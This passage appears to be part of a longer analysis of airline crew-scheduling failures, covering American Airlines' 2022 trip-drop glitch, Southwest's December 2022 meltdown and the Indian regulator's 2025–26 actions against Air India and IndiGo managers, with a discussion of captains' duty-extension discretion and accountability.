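Halting approvals does not reverse those already given. Restoring an earlier copy of the schedule can create new problems if pilots have changed trips since. Suppose Carla drops her Christmas Eve trip at 02:10 and picks up a better-paid one that starts on the 27th. Dan then picks up her old trip. If the airline restores Carla's schedule from 02:00, it has two pilots for the Christmas Eve trip and none for the later one. If it leaves Carla with both trips, she may not get the rest she needs between them. Someone has to trace the changes that resulted from each wrong approval, and more changes can accumulate while they do so.

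The airline's records also don't show what pilots do at home after their time off is approved. In NPR's *American Airlines and Pilots Work Out Deal to Save Holiday Flights* (2017), union spokesman Dennis Tajer described pilots telling their families that they had Christmas off for the first time in ten years. A pilot in that position may have bought plane tickets or invited relatives, and a spouse may have arranged time off work. If the airline reverses the approval, the pilot and the family bear the consequences of its mistake.

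In 2022 pilots had much less time to make plans, because American restored most trips within hours. Yet the union contested the reversal even more firmly, because its case rested mainly on the contract. One Mile at a Time's *American Airlines’ Pilot Scheduling Glitch Fiasco* reproduced the union's message to pilots: "Management has no contractual mechanism to just add flying to your schedules." The union added that they had dropped their trips legally and should enjoy their time off. On 5 July Sicher told them they did not have to fly anything management had added.

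Besides the wording of the contract, this position has a good argument in its favor. The airline's system answers pilots' requests, and if management may withdraw any answer it later calls a mistake, no pilot can safely plan around an approved day off. The airline also had not always undone software errors that hurt pilots. Skift's *American Airlines Potential Holiday Pilot Shortage, Explained* (2017) reports that in December 2016 the airline's software may have unfairly assigned 200 pilots to work on Christmas, and that American offered them double pay.

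The airline argued that the system should never have permitted the trades. Letting the trades stand would have left thousands of flights short of crew in a busy month, and passengers had no part in the mistake. Some pilots probably realised that something was wrong when the system let them drop trips freely while staffing was tight. One Mile at a Time compares the episode to customers rushing to buy a fare that an airline published by mistake.

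American had a strong reason to want the trips back, but these arguments do not show that it could order pilots to fly them. One Mile at a Time, which was largely neutral in the dispute, wrote that the union was technically correct because the contract had no exception for mistakes. The two sides settled within days, without a ruling on that point.

### The price of the settlement

Robert Isom, the airline's chief executive, spent part of the holiday negotiating with the union by telephone. Mui (2022), in *American Airlines pilots will get paid triple because of a computer error*, reports that the agreement gave pilots triple pay for the affected trips and double pay for future peak holidays such as Christmas and Thanksgiving. Abend, a former American Airlines pilot, writes in *Inside the American Airlines Scheduling Disaster That Wasn't* that the affected trips earned double pay. The accounts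 may differ because of wording, since a 200% premium on top of normal pay makes triple pay, while 200% of normal pay is double.

The union still maintained that management had no right to add the trips, but it now told pilots to fly them. According to *American Airlines Triples Pilots' Pay Amid Recent Scheduling Glitch* (Liddy-Davis, 2022), the union added that anyone who still wanted to drop a trip could use the normal trading tools. Tajer told Mui that all the trips were back on pilots' schedules by 7 July.

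If all 37,000 hours earned triple pay, the extra cost was $7.4 million for every $100 of average hourly pay. The 2023 agreement set hourly rates on a Boeing 737-800 from about $108 for a new first officer to $337 for the most senior captains. An accountable owner with the power to approve such a premium could have made an offer on the first morning. Instead, the matter went to the chief executive while the union was telling pilots to stay at home.

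Premium pay also creates a fairness problem, because a pilot who dropped a trip during the fault and got it back earned extra for flying it, while a colleague who noticed the fault and left their schedule alone earned the normal rate. The forum pilot from 2017 noticed the fault, left their schedule alone, and expected to fly home on Christmas Day.

An airline and a union could agree on a rule for reversing approved drops before the next error. For example, a drop might remain provisional until noon the following day, after which the airline could give the trip back to the pilot only with the pilot's consent and at a set pay premium. The airline would have a morning to find a fault like the one in 2022, and pilots would know when they could count on the time off.

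## Southwest Airlines: crew scheduling in December 2022

Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December 2022, after a winter storm separated many of its crews from their assigned aircraft. More than 13,000 of those cancellations came between 24 and 29 December, after the storm had ended, according to Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* Unlike American's scheduling software, which had approved changes too freely, Southwest's crew software had to work from outdated records because changes came faster than staff could record them.

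The two main accounts come from a February 2023 hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2024). Watterson (2023) testified as Southwest's chief operating officer, and Murray (2023) as president of its pilots' union. Neither was neutral, because the airline was under federal investigation and the union wanted a larger part in rebuilding the airline's systems.

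### Two systems, two plans

Southwest's flight crews generally work three days at a time, starting and ending at one of eleven crew bases and flying across the network in between. The airline therefore has to bring together an aircraft, two pilots and flight attendants for each departure, and they may be arriving from different cities.

When weather disrupts flights, Southwest's dispatchers use Baker, a program the airline built, to work out new routes for aircraft and passengers. Crew schedulers use General Electric's SkySolver, which suggests crew assignments for the changed flights and runs on top of a separate scheduling system.

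According to Murray, Baker did not take proper account of crews. Suppose snow stops a flight from Denver to Phoenix. Baker can assign another aircraft, already parked in Phoenix, to that evening's flight to San Diego. But the two pilots for the evening flight are stuck in Denver, so SkySolver has to find two others in Phoenix who have enough working hours left. If there are none, the airline cancels the flight, which leaves San Diego short of an aircraft, and the dispatchers have to run Baker again.

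Baker's best plan under its own hard constraints could still be impossible to crew. SkySolver also planned pilots and flight attendants separately, so it could find one group for a flight but not the other. A few reserve crew members can fill such gaps on an ordinary day, but in a large disruption, each attempt to repair one group's plan can break the other's.

### The storm, 21 to 23 December

Southwest normally prepares for a storm by cancelling flights in batches well before departure, which gives schedulers time to move crews. On 20 December its managers told the union that Chicago Midway might close completely and that Denver would lose some flights. The managers believed they had ample time.

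Southwest's plan limited flights to the number of aircraft it expected to de-ice each hour. Watterson told the senators that this estimate was based on earlier storms and proved wrong at both airports. The cold also affected the hydraulics of the boarding bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. In Denver the temperature fell to −8°F (−22°C) and visibility to a quarter of a mile.

Southwest cancelled almost all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and almost all its Midway flights from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December. These were its two largest stations, and a quarter of its flight crews started work there. When a crew could not leave Denver on the first day of a three-day assignment, the flights it was due to operate elsewhere on the second and third days were also left without a crew.

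By the morning of 22 December, crew schedulers had planned for delays, duty limits and rest, but a rapid rise in late cancellations made them start again. In a memo the next day, the vice president of flight operations blamed pilots' sick calls, fatigue and low take-up of overtime. Murray objected that Southwest had tried to save money by using reserve pilots before overtime volunteers, and had changed this order too late. Southwest's executives later told investors that the airline had had enough staff and aircraft for the holiday schedule.

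### Crew records fall behind, 24 to 26 December

As the storm moved east, communication broke down between the airline's central control room, its airport control centers and its crew schedulers. Southwest stopped cancelling flights in planned batches and began cancelling them in waves, many less than two hours before departure.

Schedulers could not enter the resulting changes fast enough. Watterson explained that without updated crew schedules, the software could not find crews for the flights that lacked them. Suppose Southwest cancelled a captain's flight from Denver to Baltimore, but the records still place her in Baltimore. The solver can assign her to a departure from Baltimore without breaking any hard constraint or producing an error message. The airline discovers the mistake when nobody arrives to fly the aircraft. Another captain may be available in Baltimore but unassigned because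 the records place him somewhere else.

The bad assignment may then cause another late cancellation, which adds more changes to the queue. The London ambulance dispatch system had fallen into a similar loop when its records of ambulance positions became unreliable.

Southwest could not use SkySolver to break the loop. According to Travel Weekly, Watterson said on the airline's January earnings call that the software was very good at changing future schedules but could not go back and record changes that had already happened. In an interview that Murray quoted, chief executive Bob Jordan similarly said the technology was "having to solve problems that were already in the past".

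Crews telephoned schedulers to report where they were, jamming the lines and spending hours on hold, while schedulers tracked people by hand. Over Christmas, crew scheduling told dispatchers that it could not handle any more inquiries. The hotel booking system could not handle so many short-notice reassignments, and crews without rooms could not get the rest they needed before flying again. The union estimated that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours during the disruption.

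By the night of 26 December, schedulers were matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. This fallback was far too slow for a national airline at Christmas, though it might have worked for a few dozen flights. The schedulers also still lacked reliable information about where crew members were.

### Why cancelling more flights helped

On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel about two thirds of its flights for the next three days. In its *Final Summary and Action Plan*, Southwest Airlines (2023) put the reduced schedule at about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000. The airline used the time to move crews and aircraft into position and resumed a normal schedule on 30 December.

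Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 600 changes to crew assignments arrive every hour and the schedulers can process 400. The backlog grows by 200 an hour, so 2,400 changes are waiting after 12 hours. The airline then cuts its flights. If $B$ is the backlog, $c$ the number of changes the schedulers can process in an hour and $a$ the number still arriving, the time needed to clear the backlog is

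$$T = \frac{B}{c-a}.$$

If the cut reduces new changes to 300 an hour, the schedulers can also process 100 old ones an hour and clear the backlog in 24 hours. If it reduces them to 200, clearing the backlog takes 12 hours. If it reduces them only to 400, the backlog stops growing but never clears.

| Hours before the cut | Changes waiting | Wait for the newest change | Time to clear at 300 new changes an hour | Time to clear at 200 new changes an hour |
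|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 1.5 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 | 1,200 | 3 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 12 | 2,400 | 6 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 | 4,800 | 12 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |

Waiting until the twelfth hour instead of the sixth therefore doubles the recovery time. The third column shows how far the records fall behind if staff deal with changes in the order they arrive. After four hours, a new change waits two hours. From then on, if a flight is due to leave in less than two hours, schedulers won't reach a new change to its crew until after its scheduled departure.

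Real schedulers also slow down as a backlog grows, because they have to answer more calls and search for more people. If their capacity in the example fell from 400 to 300 changes an hour, cutting new changes to 300 would not shrink the backlog. The cut also creates work. If it added 1,200 changes to the 2,400 already waiting, schedulers who handled 400 changes an hour and received 200 new ones would need 18 hours to clear the backlog instead of 12. Still, an airline that cancels a whole day's flights in advance can process many of those changes together, which it cannot do when it cancels flights one at a time at the gate.

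Murray called the cut crude. He said Southwest cancelled any flight it thought had no crew, although very few of the cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain or first officer. He also said the cut broke more connections between crews and aircraft. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were "deadheading", or travelling as passengers, and one pilot spent five days only deadheading. In some cases Southwest could not switch a deadheading pilot to fly the aircraft he was on. It also flew 517 empty aircraft to new positions, many on routes where it had cancelled passenger flights.

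These figures show how much Southwest lost in the reset, and they are good evidence that it had enough pilots. They don't show that it could have flown the cancelled flights, because its records may have had the wrong locations for the pilots assigned to them. Murray wanted dispatchers to consider crew availability when choosing which flights to cancel. That would have been a better method on 22 December, when the airline still had a reasonable idea of where its crews were. By 26 December, it may no longer have had the information to choose carefully.

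### The airline's account and the union's

| | Southwest's account | The pilots' union's account |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Too little capacity for extreme winter weather, especially in Denver and Chicago | Managers who ignored years of warnings and failed to modernise |
| Crew software | Kept working, but late changes overwhelmed it and the staff using it | One part of an outdated patchwork that could not handle mass late cancellations |
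| Earlier warnings | The union had warned of "some of the issues", and the airline had been investing in crew scheduling | The union had warned the airline about technology and crew scheduling since 2014 |
| Cut of 26 December | A successful reset | A blunt measure that displaced more crews |

The union's best evidence is from October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida left Southwest unable to manage its crews. The airline cancelled more than 2,200 flights over a holiday weekend, at a cost of $75 million. In November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that Southwest was one thunderstorm or one router failure away from "a complete meltdown". The December storm was unusually severe, but Southwest had already seen that bad weather in one region could disrupt crews across its network.

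When asked why the airline had not acted on the warnings, Watterson said it had been working on part of the problem, without success. Southwest had upgraded the crew system earlier in 2022, but its wider modernisation of crew technology was still at an early stage, while the new maintenance system was already finished. He said the difference reflected timing rather than priority, although doing the crew work later had the same effect as giving it a lower priority.

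His claim that the software "didn't stop working" is accurate but leaves out a lot. On 26 December he had told employees that they needed a solver to match available crews with aircraft quickly and accurately, and admitted, "Our system today cannot do that." A monitor that only checks whether a program is running would not have detected this problem. It would have been more useful to track how many changes were waiting and how long ago anyone had confirmed each crew member's location.

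Murray blamed Southwest's own practices because other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. General Electric later developed a fix for clearing a backlog of broken crew schedules, and Southwest described it as a solution for other airlines too. This suggests that SkySolver also had a weakness, which other airlines had not exposed, perhaps because they had fewer late changes to process. The weakness doesn't clear Southwest's managers, because the late cancellations resulted largely from the airline's own planning and poor communication.

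Neither account blames the route network. Murray said point-to-point flying was an advantage when managers ran it well, and Jordan told investors in March 2023 that the airline needed no structural changes to its business model or network, according to Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan*. Southwest hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to review the failure, and the review included more than 50 interviews with employees and union representatives. The published findings are the airline's own summary, so they are much less independent than those of the public inquiry in London.

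### Who was responsible for the join

Dispatchers used Baker, while crew schedulers used SkySolver. Neither witness named a manager whose job was to make sure the two plans matched. Southwest listed "compartmentalized communications" and process gaps between important workgroups among the root causes. Murray said departments passed information up and down but hardly at all to one another.

As chief operating officer, Watterson presumably had authority over both dispatchers and crew schedulers, but he could not compare their plans every hour. Someone accountable for keeping the two plans consistent would have needed the power to reject an aircraft plan that had no crews, and a budget to connect the two systems. That person could also have limited how many late cancellations dispatchers could make on their own authority. If each late cancellation forces six changes and schedulers can process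 400 changes an hour, dispatchers can make about 66 an hour before the backlog starts to grow. Beyond that number, they would have to agree a larger cut with crew scheduling.

After the failure, Southwest put the department that plans its flights and routes under the same senior leader as the control center that runs the daily operation. It also described organisational changes to improve coordination between those two groups and crew scheduling, but its summary does not list crew scheduling under that leader. It is therefore unclear whether the change gave one person responsibility for matching aircraft and crew plans.

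### Thresholds and reserve schedulers

Southwest upgraded a dashboard of early warning signs, such as worsening conditions and approaching late cancellations, and added criteria for when to escalate. It also trained a group of employees who could quickly join the crew schedulers in extreme weather. The software upgrade was ready within weeks of the hearing, and the airline began writing a guide on how and when staff should use it. Crews also got better electronic tools for contacting schedulers, which should reduce time on the telephone.

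In the invented example, if reserve schedulers raised capacity from 400 to 500 changes an hour, the backlog after 12 hours would be 1,200 instead of 2,400, but it would still be growing. Extra staff give managers more time to decide on a cut and shorten the recovery afterwards. They cannot replace the cut if changes keep arriving faster than people can process them.

A threshold also needs a specified action and a person with the authority to take it. Southwest's summary mentions documented escalation procedures but doesn't specify the trigger values or who must reduce the schedule. One possible rule is that the duty manager cuts flights, without first seeking an executive's approval, when the newest change would have to wait an hour. In the example, the wait reaches that limit after two hours, with 400 changes waiting. If the cut reduced new changes to 200 an hour, schedulers would clear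 the backlog in another two hours.

To set such a threshold, an airline must know how many crew changes its staff can process. When a senator asked Watterson whether Southwest had ever run a worst-case scenario, he described its estimates of how many aircraft it could de-ice an hour but did not mention an equivalent figure for crew changes. Southwest later worked on an agreed measure of airport capacity in extreme weather to help it plan cancellations earlier, but the schedulers' capacity needs a separate measure.

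### The penalty of 2023 and the credit of 2025

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest. This was 30 times larger than any earlier consumer protection fine from the department, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*.

The US Department of Transportation penalized Southwest for its treatment of customers, not for the failure of crew scheduling. It found that the airline had failed to give hundreds of thousands of customers adequate help by telephone, had not promptly told over one million passengers about changes to their flights, and had paid thousands of refunds late. Southwest denied breaking the law and said it agreed to the order only to settle the case. The department also investigated whether the airline had sold an unrealistic flight schedule, but closed that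 investigation without a finding either way.

Southwest had to pay only $35 million of the penalty to the Treasury, in three instalments. The department credited $33 million for frequent flyer points that the airline had already given to affected passengers. It credited another $72 million for a promise to issue $90 million in vouchers over three years to passengers who arrived at least three hours late for reasons within the airline's control.

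*Southwest Airlines agrees to $140m settlement for flight canceling meltdown* (Koenig, 2023) reports that the disruption cost the airline more than $1.1 billion, including refunds, extra costs and lost ticket sales. The cash part of the penalty was about 3% of that, so the airline had a much larger financial reason to fix its scheduling than the penalty.

By the end of 2025 Southwest had paid $24 million to the Treasury and owed a last instalment of $11 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) replaced that instalment with a credit for the $112.4 million the airline had invested in its control center, including better tools for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule. The department argued that passengers would benefit more from this investment than from a payment to the government. It left in place the original $140 million assessment, the voucher requirement,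 and the order not to repeat the violations.

The department supported the credit by citing Southwest's improved rankings among the ten largest American airlines. The airline ranked sixth for punctuality and eighth for the share of flights completed in 2022, and third for both in the first nine months of 2025. The department attributed the improvement to the investments. Better tools may well have helped, but rankings over many months mostly reflect ordinary operations, which were already going well before the storm. Southwest reported completing 99.1% of its flights in the part of the fourth quarter of 2022 that preceded it.

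A more direct test would simulate Denver and Midway closing on the same day, then measure how quickly schedulers processed the changes and how far crew records fell behind. At the 2023 hearing, Murray asked Congress to press Southwest to involve frontline unions in its contingency plans, including full-scale simulations and exercises. The department did not require such a test for the credit.

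## Air India and IndiGo, 2025: when a regulator holds named managers responsible for crew rosters

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), took action against individual managers at two airlines in 2025 and early 2026 over pilot scheduling. The US Department of Transportation had penalized Southwest only as a company. Regulators can single out managers more easily in aviation than in most industries, because the law requires airlines to tell them in advance who is responsible for what.

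### The accountable manager

Under the European rule, which Britain kept after leaving the European Union, every airline must appoint an accountable manager. *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, gives this person "authority for ensuring that all activities can be financed and carried out" as the rules require. The accountable manager must also set up and maintain an effective management system. The managers whom the airline nominates to keep it within the rules are ultimately responsible to the accountable manager.

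India also has the post of accountable manager. An airline there cannot get its operating certificate without one, or without separate heads of operations, maintenance and flight safety, according to *Aviation Air Transport Operations*, a guide by the law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates.

UK guidance for other aviation businesses describes the financial authority an accountable manager needs. In a maintenance company, the accountable manager is normally the chief executive. If someone else holds the post, the company should show that this person has direct access to the chief executive and enough funding for the planned work, under UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements*. For aircraft manufacturers, UK CAA's *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements* allows someone other than the chief executive only if that person's position and authority are sufficient for the job.

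An accountable manager is therefore similar to the accountable owner of a scheduling system, but answers for the whole airline. Someone more junior usually runs crew scheduling, and one question in both Indian cases is how much power the people running it had.

### Air India: breaches found after a change of software

On 20 June 2025 the DGCA ordered Air India to remove three named officials from all crew scheduling work: a divisional vice president, a chief manager of crew scheduling and an executive who planned crew schedules.

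Air India told its regulator, the DGCA, that pilots had repeatedly been scheduled and had flown despite lapses in licensing, rest and recency, according to the order quoted in NDTV's *Aviation Body Orders Removal Of 3 Air India Officials Over Crew Rostering*. Recency rules require pilots to have flown recently enough to stay in practice. India Today NE's *Days after plane crash, DGCA orders removal of Air India officials* reports that the DGCA found the three officials it ordered removed had been involved in unauthorised crew pairings.

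The breaches came to light in a review after the airline replaced its crew software, ARMS, with a system from CAE. Scroll's *DGCA tells Air India to remove three employees for lapses in* (2025), citing The Hindu, dates the change to May 2024. The timing does not show that the new software caused the breaches, because the old system may have let them through until the review exposed them, or schedulers may have worked around either system. Unauthorised pairings suggest that people's decisions contributed.

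Good records would help distinguish these explanations. An undated draft of India's revised duty-time rule, DGCA's *Duty Period, Flight Duty Period, Flight Time Limitations and Prescribed Rest Periods*, would limit access to an airline's duty records to designated staff and require the system to trace every change to its source. Before each flight, the system would also have to confirm that the pilot was within the duty and rest limits. That check would catch a missed rest period but not an expired licence, which needs a separate check.

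The DGCA called the failures systemic. It was particularly concerned that Air India had not strictly disciplined the officials "directly responsible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aviation regulator orders Air India to remove officials* (2025). The Week's *DGCA orders AI to remove 3 officials for rostering lapses* (2025) reports that the airline complied with the order and temporarily put its chief operations officer in direct charge of the control centre.

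On the same day, the DGCA sent the airline a show-cause notice, a formal demand to explain why it should not face action. The notice concerned two flights from Bengaluru to London in May that exceeded the ten-hour limit on pilots' flight time. A Reuters report on StratNews Global linked the removals to those flights, while The Wire treated the order and the notice as separate. The quoted passages about the software review support The Wire's version. Both outlets reported that the actions were unrelated to the fatal crash of an Air India flight in Ahmedabad on 12 June.

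### IndiGo: a winter schedule without enough pilots

IndiGo's failure followed a change in the law that the airline had known about for months. The Delhi High Court (2025) had bound the DGCA to a timetable for new rest rules, with 15 clauses due by 1 July 2025 and the other seven by 1 November. The rules lengthened pilots' weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours. They also counted any work between midnight and 6 am as night duty, where the period had previously ended at 5 am.

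That extra hour can make a large difference to a short-haul airline. Suppose a pilot reports at 5:30 am and flies four short flights in 11.5 hours. If night ends at 5 am, this is an ordinary duty, and the draft rule allows 12 hours for four landings. If night ends at 6 am, the same duty becomes a night duty, limited to 10 hours and two landings. The airline then needs a second crew for the last two flights or has to start the duty later. A scheduling team can enter the new hard constraint quickly, but hiring and training more pilots takes much longer.

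IndiGo had assured the authorities that it would comply fully with the new pilot duty rules and was ready for its winter schedule, according to a government statement to India's Parliament. Hindustan Times' *IndiGo to follow revised pilot duty norms* (2026) reports that the airline then cancelled at least 5,500 flights in the first week of December. On 3–5 December alone, it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, disrupting travel for more than 300,000 passengers. IndiGo blamed minor technical faults, the winter schedule, congestion, weather and the new rules.

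A committee of four DGCA officials attributed the disruption to "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, and deficiencies in software support and management oversight, according to The Wire. IndiGo had stretched rosters to maximise duty periods. The Tribune reports that the airline relied heavily on moving pilots as passengers, swapping aircraft between flights and extending duties, which left little room to recover from a delay.

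Over-optimisation is a different problem from deficient software, because a solver can follow its rules correctly and still produce a bad roster, as in the shop example. Here, the bad roster was one with no spare pilots. In its draft, the DGCA told airlines to keep an "adequate buffer margin" in their rosters but gave no figure, so each airline had to choose a number before its software could enforce one. IndiGo's crew buffer in December was zero, according to Republic World's *IndiGo Implements New FDTL Norms as DGCA Exemption Ends* (2026).

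InterGlobe Aviation, the company that runs IndiGo, received eight orders from the DGCA on 17 January 2026. Its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026), a stock exchange filing, lists the action against managers by job title.

| Post | Action | Reason in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Caution | Inadequate overall oversight of flight operations |
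| Chief operating officer, who was the accountable manager | Warning | Failure to assess the effects of the winter schedule and new rest rules |
| Senior vice president, operations control centre | Warning; IndiGo must relieve him of operational duties and give him no accountable post | None given |
| Deputy head of flight operations, head of crew resource planning, director of flight operations | Warnings | Operational, supervisory and roster-management lapses |

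The regulator also fined IndiGo 222 million rupees: 18 million for six separate violations and 3 million a day for 68 days of non-compliance with the new rest rules. That is less than 740 rupees for each passenger affected on 3–5 December. Mark Martin, an aviation consultant quoted by Outlook Business, called the fine the "bare minimum".

The DGCA also had leverage through a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it will release in stages as it verifies IndiGo's reforms. Free Press Journal reports that in its letters to executives, the DGCA also threatened tougher personal action, possibly including licence suspensions, if such planning failures happened again.

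Republic World, citing officials, reported that by February IndiGo had raised its crew buffer to 3% and its standby crew to at least 15%. It planned for 7.2 sets of crew per aircraft, up from 7.1 in January. These changes address the shortage directly, but the figures cover only the first weeks of recovery.

### The regulator relaxes its own rule

On 5 December, during the cancellations, the DGCA exempted IndiGo from two paragraphs of the new rules until 10 February. These paragraphs widened the definition of night duty and tightened the limits on it (Patel, 2026, *IndiGo now fully prepared to implement FDTL norms, informs DGCA*). In return, IndiGo had to send the regulator hourly flight data and weekly or fortnightly reports. DGCA inspectors also watched operations from the airline's control centre.

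To stabilise flights for stranded passengers, the regulator temporarily exempted IndiGo from part of a fatigue rule that the airline had failed to prepare for. Any competitor that had hired extra pilots in time had paid to meet requirements that IndiGo could, for a while, ignore.

The DGCA could instead have cut IndiGo's flights to match the pilots available, much as Southwest did when it cut two thirds of its schedule. The DGCA did this in part when it reduced IndiGo's winter schedule by 10%, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Disruptions in Dec*. A deeper cut could have protected pilots' rest, but more journeys would have been cancelled.

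The daily fine covers the 68 days from 5 December to 10 February, exactly the period of the exemption, which makes the exemption harder to interpret. When IndiGo received the orders on 17 January, 24 of those days were still to come. If the fine was for not complying with the two paragraphs that the DGCA had set aside, IndiGo was in effect paying 3 million rupees a day for permission to schedule pilots under looser limits.

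IndiGo's exemption ended on time, but the DGCA also postponed parts of the new rules more widely. Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports that it deferred the second phase, due in November 2025, after IndiGo's disruption. In October 2026 it moved the deadline for full implementation to 31 March 2027. According to Sam's *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (2026), this was the third extension, and it came nearly a year after the date the court had bound the regulator to. Airlines had cited rising costs and the extra crew they would need.

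Pilots' groups have opposed these delays, and one challenged the exemptions in the Delhi High Court. In September 2026 the Federation of Indian Pilots complained that temporary exemptions had become prolonged practice (*Pilots' body urges DGCA to strictly enforce flight duty hours*, The New Indian Express, 2026). IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, wants the rules themselves reviewed because, he argues, they make pilots less productive and Indian airlines less competitive (*IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*, Free Press Journal).

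Pilots benefit from shorter hours and airlines from lower costs, so neither is a neutral judge of how much rest is enough. The criticism of the DGCA doesn't depend on the answer to that question. An airline that expects the regulator to postpone a rule has less reason to hire the pilots it needs to comply, and the resulting shortage then becomes the argument for postponing the rule again.

### The captain's discretion

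Aviation rules also contain a much narrower exception that lets a captain change a flight duty period on the day. This period runs from when a crew member reports for work until the engines stop after the last flight. An airline's planners must keep it within a maximum that depends on the starting time and the number of flights. If something unforeseen happens at or after reporting time, the captain can override that maximum within fixed bounds.

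The UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* sets out those bounds in Britain's copy of the European rule. The captain may add up to two hours, or three if extra pilots are on board to let the crew take turns resting. If a further delay arises after the last take-off, the flight may continue to its destination or an alternate airport. The captain may also shorten the rest that follows, but not to less than ten hours.

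The captain must also shorten the duty, lengthen the rest or both if unforeseen circumstances could cause severe fatigue. Before changing duty or rest in either direction, the captain must ask all crew members how alert they are.

Any extra time the airline plans in advance reduces how much the captain can extend the duty. For example, two pilots who report at 08:00 for two flights have a basic maximum of 13 hours, which the captain could extend to 15. The airline may plan a 14-hour duty up to twice in seven days, with additional rest. The captain's two hours still count from the basic maximum, so the captain could then add only one hour.

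If a diversion then adds a third flight, the basic maximum falls to 12.5 hours. The captain can extend that by two hours to 14.5, half an hour more than the airline had planned. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, gives the same half-hour figure in its guidance. It also stresses that European regulators allow the captain to judge whether a longer duty could be safe on that day, but have not declared the two extra hours safe.

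India's draft and the American rule divide the decision differently.

| | Europe and Britain | India (draft) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Captain, after asking the crew about alertness | Captain consults the other pilots and gives their consent to the head of operations | Captain and airline together |
| Longest extension for two pilots | 2 hours of duty | 2 hours of duty and 1 hour of flight time | 2 hours of duty, for problems that arise before take-off |
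| Limit on repeated use | No fixed number; airline reviews the pattern | 8 extra hours of duty and 4 of flight time in 28 days | Only one extension over 30 minutes before a specified rest period |
| Report to the regulator | Within 28 days if the change exceeds 1 hour | Monthly, covering all extensions | Within 10 days |

In the United States, *§ 117.19 Flight duty period extensions* requires both the airline and the captain to agree to a longer duty, so either can refuse. In Europe, the captain reports every extension or shortened rest to the airline. If the change is more than an hour, the airline adds its comments and sends a copy of the report to the regulator.

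When a captain extends a duty period, the report needs enough detail for someone to check the decision. The Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia's *Pilot-in-Command’s Discretion Report* (2026), a form for these extensions, records the length of the preceding rest, the maximum duty allowed and any rest taken partway through. An inspector can compare those figures with the captain's explanation.

Reports can also reveal a bad schedule. If crews on one route extend their duty every Friday because the flight is always late, the airline is relying on the captain's discretion to operate its schedule. EASA's *FAQ n.47598*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, tells airlines to leave enough margin in their schedules to prevent this. Under India's draft, an airline must change the schedule or its crew arrangements if captains use their discretion for similar reasons on more than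 20% of occasions. On a route with 28 duty periods, six such extensions would be enough to require a change.

The captain thus has limited authority over the day's assignment and must explain any use of it. The airline must also have a non-punitive process for using this discretion. Captains can still feel strong pressure to extend a duty when a full aircraft is waiting, especially if the airline has no standby crew. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FTL.205(f) Flight Duty Period (FDP)* therefore advises against using the discretion at an airline's main bases, where reserve crew should be available. An airline with a crew buffer as small as IndiGo's in December would have struggled to follow that advice.

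### Does naming a manager create a scapegoat?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a company might name a manager as responsible for its scheduling system so that only that manager is blamed when something goes wrong.

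Air India's case partly fits this description. The DGCA called the failures systemic but removed three people below the company's top management. They ran or planned crew scheduling, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for the schedules. Their roles do not show that they could have delayed the software change, paid for more checks or cancelled flights when there were too few qualified pilots.

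The order followed the airline's own disclosures, so it could also make managers at other airlines hesitate to report similar breaches. Captains, by contrast, have a non-punitive process for reporting their use of discretion. Still, a regulator cannot excuse every breach an airline discloses, or the airline could keep breaking rest rules as long as it reported them.

The officials may also have had time to act. ePlane AI, an aviation website, reports that Air India's internal audit found the problems in February 2025 and that the DGCA gave the airline three months to correct them. If that is right, the regulator acted only after the deadline had passed, which weakens the claim that it picked the nearest people to blame. It would still matter whether the three officials had the means to meet the deadline.

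At IndiGo the regulator sanctioned more senior managers, cautioning the chief executive and warning the accountable manager, but it gave the heaviest sanction to the head of the control centre. A control centre works with the pilots and flights it has on the day, so by December its head could do little about the size of the winter schedule or the number of pilots the airline had hired. The inquiry had put much of the blame on that kind of planning. The accountable manager's warning was for those decisions, and the orders did not require that person's removal.

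The control centre may also have made mistakes. The Pioneer's *IndiGo fined INR 22.2 cr for December chaos* lists "improper delegation of operational control" among the violations behind the fine, which suggests that the people formally responsible for decisions were not the ones making them. If so, replacing one manager would not be enough, because the successor would face the same confusion about who was in charge.

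Requiring the named person to hold real power is the best reply to the scapegoat objection. The guidance for maintenance companies calls for proof of funding and access to the chief executive before anything goes wrong. For crew scheduling, a regulator could ask whether the person can refuse a flight schedule that has too few pilots, pay for standby crew and suspend automatic assignments, and could ask for an example of the person doing so. A person who has those powers and doesn't use them is answering for their own decision, but if they can only pass on a warning, the responsibility belongs to whoever received it.

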